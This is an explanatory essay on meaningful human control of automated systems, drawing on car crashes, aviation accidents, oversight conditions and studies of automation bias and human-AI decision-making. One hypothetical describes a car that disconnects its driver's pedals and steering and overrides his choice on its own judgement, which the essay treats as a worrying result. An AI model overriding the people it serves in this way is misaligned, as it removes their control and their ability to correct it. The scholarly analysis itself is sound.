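A dual-mode car drives itself some of the time, but its driver must take over when the system cannot handle a situation. In 2016, a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry, and the Tesla driver died. Drivers using Autopilot were required to stay alert and be ready to steer at any time, and Tesla argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car properly despite several warnings.

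Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain why tracing was probably weak. The driver may have overestimated the car, which Tesla advertised as having an "autopilot", and he may not have known how badly people take over after long inactivity. More generally, manufacturers may understand these limits but not expect to answer for the danger, because they use their terms and conditions to make drivers responsible.

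Whether the car satisfied tracking depends on which of the driver's reasons one considers. A driver may turn the wheel to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and go home to be well rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put these reasons on a scale from proximal, meaning close to the action, to distal. Distal reasons are usually more complex and further from the action in time, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones. The scale extends beyond the driver to traffic laws and society's values, so it also helps identify other people who may have some control over the car.

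The scale concerns only the order of reasons. A vehicle on Mars might respond to a command from Earth about fourteen minutes late, but the intention to steer away from a crater would still be the most proximal reason. But the delay matters a great deal for responsibility. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician loses a Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, and Matthias thinks nobody would blame the technician.

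The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also had the distal aim of arriving alive, and when he stopped paying attention, neither his actions nor the car's reliably served that aim. The car did not detect the lorry. It also could not recognise that he would not step in. If it could have, it might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Tracking therefore failed for the reason he cared about most, even though the pedals and steering wheel worked.

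Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. They give a simple rule that a more capable car could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that this allows.

In the first story, Lucy chooses to drive herself home in thick fog. The car lets her steer until she approaches a wreck she cannot see, then cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck. Her wish to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. John later reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows that he should stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to help, because his legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

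Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this car, and they note that another rule could give drivers more freedom. Their rule also leaves some conflicts unresolved. If John were taking his injured daughter to hospital, he would have a duty to her as well as to the strangers in the wreck. Both duties are distal, and their distance from the action does not show which is more important. Research on such cars continues at Delft University of Technology, where Suryana (2026) wrote a doctoral dissertation on the problem, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

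### Four properties that engineers can build and check

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four more concrete properties. These came from discussions among engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, and were illustrated with an automated car and a hiring tool that scores video interviews. The examples are not experiments, so the properties are best treated as a checklist whose value still needs testing.

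One property is a morally specified operating domain. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add the situations in which it ought to drive and the values it must respect. They give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails. For the hospital system, an engineer could ask patients, crews and doctors what the system should never do and write their answers beside the technical limits. She could then build barriers into the software, as aircraft makers do to block commands that would take a plane outside its safe limits. One barrier might stop the system from sending a child to a hospital without a children's ward. Other moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them or cannot put them into numbers. People must therefore be able to decide when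 to depart from the limits, and whether to use the system at all.

People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software leaves the steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In the hospital case, the software might count every empty bed as free, while nurses count only beds with staff to look after them. An engineer would agree on one definition with the nurses, show it on the duty officer's screen, and test whether officers understand the screen. She would also check the software's assumptions about people, such as how quickly crews answer messages, against what people actually do.

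The requirement that responsibility match ability and authority is easiest to state as an inequality, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by Flemisch and others. For each person:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and given authority only over what they are able to control. A driver may have full authority to take over from an automated car, but she is unable to do so if the car warns her at the last second. An engineer would measure how long drivers need to regain control and make the car warn them at least that far in advance. If the car can't give that much warning, the manufacturer should not make the driver responsible. The same reasoning applies to a duty officer, who can fairly be blamed only for what her time, information and training allow her to control.

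The remaining property is an explicit link between what the system does and what people decided. Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for its effects, and an investigator who starts from an outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it. An engineer might record who decided how many minutes of travel outweigh an hour of waiting, and why, then check the record by trying to trace a randomly chosen placement back to that decision. Tracing is difficult when many people and interacting technologies contribute to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property is also more demanding than the original tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that someone understood the system, but they do not explicitly require a record that would let others identify that person.

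Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They also do not say how much of each property is enough, though each is a matter of degree. The region could therefore use the list to find serious gaps in its control, but not to prove that it has enough control.

### Whose reasons count, and what kind

The hospital system has to deal with conflicting reasons. The woman with the broken hip wants to stay near home, the region wants to spread patients evenly, and Hospital 3 may want to keep its last bed for someone in greater danger. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons are relevant, and critics can fairly object that this leaves the hardest question open.

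They reply that this is a moral and political question, and that people who agree about control can still disagree on the answer. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. On their account, a board that uses the system to send poor patients to the most distant hospital is in control and deserves the blame.

Philosophers sympathetic to the account have found a further problem, which is that "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose the duty officer wants to protect patients and tells the system to avoid Hospital 3 because she wrongly believes it has an outbreak of infection. The system will avoid the hospital if it tracks her motivating reason, but will keep using it if it tracks the normative reasons.

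Guidance control seems to require responsiveness to normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

But normative reasons make it harder to say who is in control. Classical utilitarians think that everyone has the same reason to reduce suffering. If they are right, the hospital system's response to this reason does not show whether the region or the software firm controls it, since both have the reason equally. Defenders of the account could reject utilitarianism and similar theories, but that would be a large commitment for a theory of control. They could instead choose motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of guidance control. It seems better to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the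 system responds to good reasons.

This solution also has a drawback. The cruel board's system responds to the board's motivating reasons but not to the normative ones, so it would no longer satisfy the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would then have to give up their claim that the system is under meaningful human control. They could still hold the board responsible, because its members understood what the system would do and knew that others could blame them for it.

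### One phrase with several purposes

Many parties in the autonomous weapons debate could support "meaningful human control" partly because nobody had defined it precisely. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, presents Scott Robbins's questions about which people should have control, whether they control the training data, the inputs or the outputs, and whether people must keep control over the things that are meaningful in life. A doctor who finds meaning in deciding where her patients go might object to the hospital system even if its placements were perfect and someone was responsible for all of them.

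The purposes can also conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect tracking and tracing to improve safety and close responsibility gaps. But suppose duty officers who override the system usually make placements worse. Someone who wants control for safety would remove the override, while someone who wants a clearly responsible person might keep it. Neither choice would satisfy someone who wants patients to have a say.

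In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) notes that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment, yet humans can exert such control in various ways. She argues that usable military policies need a careful taxonomy of these ways.

These are good reasons to be specific, but they do not show that the concept is useless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give it a fairly definite main purpose, to keep people responsible for what autonomous systems do. A region that adopts their account should still say whether each power it gives a duty officer is meant to prevent harm, make someone answerable or give patients a voice, because a power that serves one purpose may not serve the others.

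### When the system behaves well but nobody can stop it

The case of John's car is perhaps the theory's most worrying result. Because the car follows a good reason, and legislators and engineers may understand exactly what it will do, it could satisfy both conditions even though John cannot override it. If the car mistakes a pile of rubbish for a wreck, nobody can intervene that night, although legislators could change the rule next year.

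The hospital system could raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the board fully understood the system when adopting it, accepted responsibility, and signed a twenty-year contract it had no right to end. As long as the placements respond to the relevant reasons, the system seems to meet both the tracking and tracing conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracing requires more than understanding, since they write that it calls for people "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". But their formal statement of the condition mentions only understanding, and it allows the person who understands to be someone involved in the system's design history, so the one engineer who understood the hospital system might have retired years ago. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do better because they require responsible people to have the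 ability and authority to intervene.

Another reply is that tracking requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, so a system that nobody could alter would eventually fail the condition. But the condition does not settle who may make the changes or how quickly. If only the software firm could update the hospital system, the system might track new reasons for as long as the firm cooperated. The region would then depend on the firm's goodwill, and if it wanted the power to end the scheme, it would have to secure that power separately.

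## What makes a human override real

Even if the region secures the power to end the scheme, its duty officer might be unable to change a single placement. Her override is real only if a different judgment from her would have led to a different outcome. To apply this counterfactual test to the woman with the broken hip, we suppose that the duty officer chooses Hospital 3, keep everything else about the evening the same, and follow the patient until she is in a bed. If the patient reaches Hospital 7 either way, the override did nothing. We follow her that far because the system may reverse an override after it is made.

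As with guidance control, different judgements must lead to different outcomes in a wide enough range of circumstances, because an override can pass the test once by luck. Perhaps the system always reverses the officer's choices, but on this evening the ambulance was already turning in at Hospital 3. The override would then fail for a patient further away. The region could estimate how reliably overrides work by running drills in which officers redirect imaginary patients at random times, and counting how many would arrive where the officer sent them.

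An override can also pass the test even if the officer lacks the information she would need to use it, because the test assumes she has already reached a different judgement.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to her would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she can carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). They define oversight as effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions.

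Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the task. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that ranks university applicants may only need permission to disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a pseudo-option. A button that halts a whole production line at great cost is still a real option, though an unattractive one.

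Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lacked it in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Their override passes the counterfactual test, since the pumps would have kept running if the operators had judged differently.

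A person has self-control if she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Overseeing a fleet of driverless cars may be so dull that an ordinary person cannot keep her mind on it, in which case she lacks self-control however good her equipment is. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflex as a real decision, as when a worker hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure someone.

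The remaining condition, fitting intentions, excludes a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks a person of colour highly. He has causal power, knowledge and self-control, which Sterz and colleagues together require for moral responsibility. He is therefore fully responsible for the harm he does, but his oversight is ineffective, because they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A personnel manager can fail in a more ordinary way if her job is both to invite only the best candidates and to correct unfair rankings. If correcting the ranking means inviting candidates who look weaker, she has a reason to leave it alone.

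*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Satisfying work would probably do more to relieve an overseer's boredom than to reduce racial prejudice.

The definition does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because different tasks need different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The region would have to set its own thresholds, such as how many seconds a duty officer needs to compare three hospitals.

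### Time, workload, penalties and alternatives

An employer can make a well-designed override ineffective without changing the software. The duty officer also needs enough time, a manageable workload, protection from punishment for reasonable overrides, and an alternative to choose. These requirements partly overlap with the four conditions, since a lack of time, for example, can remove both knowledge and causal power. But they are worth checking individually because managers control them directly.

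In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timing from the official accident report. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to act on because human reaction time is about that long. The driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. But she had also been looking down for the last six seconds, so she missed whatever chance she had to see the pedestrian herself.

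Too much work can have a similar effect. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and the staff who searched anyone the scanners flagged. Early accounts blamed human error, but Chiodo and colleagues point out that the staff may have had to search many people in a short time, nearly all of them unarmed. Tired staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms have little reason to take the next one seriously.

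Even mild penalties can discourage overrides. Suppose the duty officer must write a report when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in this position may leave an output alone if they expect to have trouble explaining the change. The region could also ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing is not always easier. The law can also create a penalty. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, discuss a worry that following medical algorithms will become the standard of care. A doctor who departed from the algorithm would then be liable if the patient came to harm.

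Finally, an override needs an alternative. If every other hospital is full, the duty officer can reject Hospital 7 but has nowhere better to send the woman. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The experiment doesn't show whether participants could have prevented the crash, but it suggests that an officer without alternatives may stop thinking of the placements as hers.

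### Three ways to put a person in the process

The design of the process limits what even an excellent overseer can do. Chiodo and colleagues make this precise with an oracle machine, an idealised computer from the theory of computation that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their model, the source is a person.

Under one definition, a question is a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point and still end in at least two different outputs. An emergency stop does not count as a separate output. This definition is close to the counterfactual test, and it excludes questions where every branch leads to the same result.

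Let x be a case, h(x) what the machine works out from it, and f the person's answer to whatever the machine presents. There are three basic set-ups:

1. In trivial monitoring, the output is h(x), unless the person stops the machine. The machine computes a total function, which means that it has an answer for every case without the person's help.
2. In endpoint action, the output is f(h(x)). The machine turns the case into a single question, and the person's answer is final. This is a many-one reduction.
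3. In involved interaction, the machine asks repeatedly, and each question can depend on earlier answers. The second question, for example, depends on both x and f(h(x)). The number of questions need not have a limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

| Set-up | What the duty officer could do | What it implies for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let a placement go ahead or block it | She can answer at most for failing to stop a bad placement |
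| Endpoint action | Choose one of three hospitals the system offers | Her choice is easy to identify, but she may not know how the system picked the three |
| Involved interaction | Discuss the patient's needs with the system as it searches | She has more influence, but it is harder to tell which contribution caused a bad result |

"Trivial" describes only the person's effect on the computation. An officer who can do nothing but block placements at Hospital 7 may still save lives if the hospital is on fire. Her block passes the counterfactual test, but it is not a real query, and she has no say in where the patients go instead.

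Endpoint action depends heavily on what a person does at one moment. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the cathedral's alarm, which did not use AI, sent the monitoring office a message that did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, telephoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the fire brigade was called more than thirty minutes after the first detection. A person had to confirm the fire before anyone called for help, and the alarm provided too little information to do so quickly.

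The mathematics also does not account for human limits. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) options. A duty officer could answer the twenty questions but could not read through a million options. A real query also does not have to call for judgement. A system could ask her what one plus one is and make the placement depend on the answer.

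Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to contribute what they know and to notice errors. But they argue that, unavoidably, the more a person and a machine influence each other, the harder it is to explain who or what caused the result, even with a complete log.

The argument seems too strong because it equates predicting a computation with explaining it afterwards. Nobody can predict a chess game, but anyone with a record of the moves can replay it and look for the mistake. Similarly, if the hospital system is deterministic and keeps a log, an engineer can change one of the officer's answers and run the system again. She cannot recover how the officer would have answered the new questions that followed. Some ability to explain the outcome is therefore lost, but good records can reduce that loss.

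When nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues suggest looking at English claims by workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. No one could show whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so one responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a worker could recover full damages from any one employer. Either rule would stop a software firm from escaping liability merely because the duty officer was also involved. But exposure is much easier to measure than influence over a joint decision.

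### A real override can do harm

The effect of an override can shrink quickly. Suppose the hospital system makes 1,000 placements, 50 of which are wrong, and duty officers review a random half of all placements.

| Stage | Share of errors that pass | Errors remaining in the process |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes an error | – | 50 |
| An officer reviews the placement | 50% | 25 |
| She notices the error | 40% | 10 |
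| She changes the placement | 50% | 5 |
| The change takes effect in time | 90% | 4.5 |

The officers correct 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9% of the errors. This leaves 45.5 of the 50 errors in place, even though no single rate looks disastrous.

Officers also make mistakes. If they wrongly change 1% of the 950 correct placements, they add 9.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 55 even after counting the errors they correct. On average, 14 patients go somewhere different because an officer judged differently, so the override is real, but about two thirds of those patients go to a worse place.

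Reviewing more placements would not help. The officers see only half of the correct placements and wrongly change 2% of those they see. If they reviewed everything at the same rates, they would correct 9 errors and add 19, for a total of 60 errors. Better selection could help a great deal, and Sterz and colleagues recommend considering tools that choose which outputs people review. If such a tool picked out 100 placements that included 40 of the errors, officers working at the same rates would correct 7.2 errors and wrongly change 1.2 correct placements, reducing the total to 44.

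Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. The original arrangement would still be worthwhile if the errors the officers corrected were, on average, more than about 2.1 times as serious as those they added. This could easily be true if they mostly corrected errors that put patients in mortal danger and mostly added errors that made journeys longer. The region would have to measure both kinds of error to find out. Research on real reviewers has had mixed results.

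### Adding a person to fix a machine

Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person will supply whatever a machine lacks. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as an early one that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up for air traffic control in 1951. On such lists, machines are good at routine tasks and people at improvising, so it seems natural to automate the routine work and have a person step in when something unusual happens.

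Even if lists of human and machine strengths are accurate, pairing a human with a machine does not guarantee the strengths of both, because working together changes what each one does. A person who only watches a machine loses practice at the task she must take over in an emergency. She also has to stay alert for long periods, which people do badly. The combination can have the delays of a slow human and the rigidity of a machine.

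Giving the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain more manual control made the ship harder to control. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The text showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman noticed it. In August 2017, the ship turned unexpectedly and collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors.

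Human review is still worth using if it is done carefully. Michigan once let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. The figures also suggest that having a human reviewer can be much better than having none and still be far from good enough.

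Correcting errors is only one reason to include a person. Crootof and colleagues list eight others: keeping a system safe when it breaks down, giving reasons, respecting people's dignity, making someone accountable, showing that the authorities have done something, slowing the process, protecting jobs, and helping people use the system. These aims can conflict. For example, keeping a doctor in an automated clinic protects her job but may lead to more injured patients. Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers decide what the person is for and then regulate the person and machine together.

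### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and, as Crootof and colleagues add, the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

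Her account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, causing a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed wrong.

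The pilots did make a basic error, but news reports focused on it much more than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace. Elish finds a similar bias in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not people can take over well in that time. Under that standard, a failed handover is treated as the pilot's failure.

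Moral crumple zones do not form after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the inquiry and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not legal liability. A few well-known accidents also cannot show how common the pattern is.

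However, perceptions and legal outcomes can coincide. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver in the Uber crash bore all the criminal liability, even though the company had failed to act on safety flaws. Uber's software had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver was at fault for looking away, but this does not explain why she alone should answer for the death.

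The principle that people should answer only for what they can control applies here too. If a patient dies after the duty officer confirms a bad placement, an investigator should first work out whether any reasonable officer could have prevented the death. If not, the investigator should investigate the people who designed her job.

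## What studies find when people oversee algorithms

Whether a reasonable duty officer could have prevented a patient's death depends partly on how good trained people are at noticing a system's mistakes. Psychologists and engineers first studied this in pilots and plant operators, and researchers now also study judges, social workers and bank staff. Their results differ widely, and some of the reasons are now fairly clear.

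### Automation bias and the control problem

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. A duty officer makes an error of commission if she sends a patient to Hospital 7 on the system's advice even though a nurse has just told her the ward is closed. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a patient who is getting worse because the system raised no alert. Complacency is a closely related failure in which people check a machine less and less because it has usually been right.

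Much of the early evidence comes from cockpits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews this work and reports that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on automation, while having to answer to others reduces this automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

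People can also rely on a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks, such as working out which part of an aircraft has failed, where the right answer is knowable in principle, and algorithm aversion mainly in forecasting, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. A duty officer does both, since she has to know whether a bed is free now and predict whether the patient will get worse on the way to it.

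In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues called the tendency of people supervising a reliable machine to become complacent, over-reliant or too unsure of themselves to challenge it the "control problem". They argued that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. They also favoured giving people and algorithms the parts of the work that each does well.

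But if the algorithm is much better than people, it is hard to see how people could check it. Green takes this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Organisations adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its work, which can be harder than doing the work.

### Laboratory experiments

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which members of the public used risk scores to make predictions about criminal defendants. In Green's summary of this and similar research, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are bad at telling when the advice is wrong and usually do worse when they depart from it. Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In a later experiment, seeing a score led people to give risk more weight in simulated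 decisions about pretrial release, apparently without noticing the change. A duty officer whose screen shows travel times in large figures might likewise give travel time more weight.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each of the 370 measured effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

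| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. In one set of experiments, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

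This is discouraging for the hospital system, which probably does better than the duty officer on ordinary placements. If she made the final choice in every case, the results would probably be better than hers alone but worse than the system's alone. It might be wiser to let her decide only when she knows more than the system, such as when a crew reports something that isn't in any database. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance like this. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the benefit remains unproven.

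The experiments varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. They looked only at performance measures, such as accuracy, and not at the other reasons for including a person. In about 85% of the measured effects, people chose from a fixed set of options, which is quite unlike supervising a software agent through a long task.

### Professionals and a discriminatory recommendation

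Most laboratory participants have no experience of the decisions they make. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

1. Members of the public, 528 in all, added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back.
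2. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" models did not.
3. Each professional chose between 12 pairs of these people, either to hire one or to lend to one. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model, which favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

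The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

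Yet the recommendations still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. A fair model removed this preference, while a generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. People can therefore absorb a system's bias even when they often disagree with it.

The professionals' own preferences also mattered, about equally in all three groups. The thirteen who later gave interviews tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

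The experiment paid people for picking good performers but not for being fair, and the generic models were more accurate (about 92% against 85%). A professional who knowingly followed a biased model may therefore have been responding to the payment, which limits what we can infer. But real employers often reward their staff in much the same way, so the payment scheme may also make the experiment more realistic.

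### Do explanations help?

Many proposals for better oversight rely on explaining the system's recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence had no significant effect on performance. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, including a minus sign beside "female", but this did not stop the discrimination.

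Asking people to commit to a choice before they see the recommendation looks more promising. Green reports that this can improve joint decisions, though he considers it an open question how far such measures can go. In the control room, the officer would pick a hospital before the screen showed the system's choice. If she handles a placement every minute, she does not have time to do this for each one, so the region could use it only for selected cases.

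### Two studies of child protection

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether staff notice wrong scores in real cases. The hotline receives reports of possible abuse or neglect, and its staff decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

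For some time, the tool wrongly read certain items in the families' records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

The tool clearly influenced staff. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after August 2016, but among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

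Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. When they did investigate, the agency provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high had little effect on what staff did, except in the top range.

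These results are encouraging, but the correct score is only a prediction, so a worker who investigated a family with a wrongly inflated score did not necessarily make a mistake. The later decision to provide services is a useful check, but the same agency makes that decision, so it is not an independent measure of harm to the child.

To explain why staff coped so well, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and those who join later might lack that experience. The tool didn't explain its scores, and it's unclear whether this helped. If it had displayed the figures it was using, staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

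Staff in Allegheny County also seem to have corrected some of the tool's racial bias. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers who used it. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county.

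A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that a tool and its users can work well together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let child-protection teams in another American county consult a similar score for a random selection of reported families (the sample was 4,681). Teams of about five decided which families to visit. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

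Grimon and Mills then linked the families to hospital records, so their measure of success did not depend on the agency's opinion. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. The teams investigated no more families than before, but chose them better. They also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but this result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

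Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that, because the score already summarised each family's history, they talked more about how the family's situation had changed, which the score did not capture. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, but the teams had to decide whether a visit would help.

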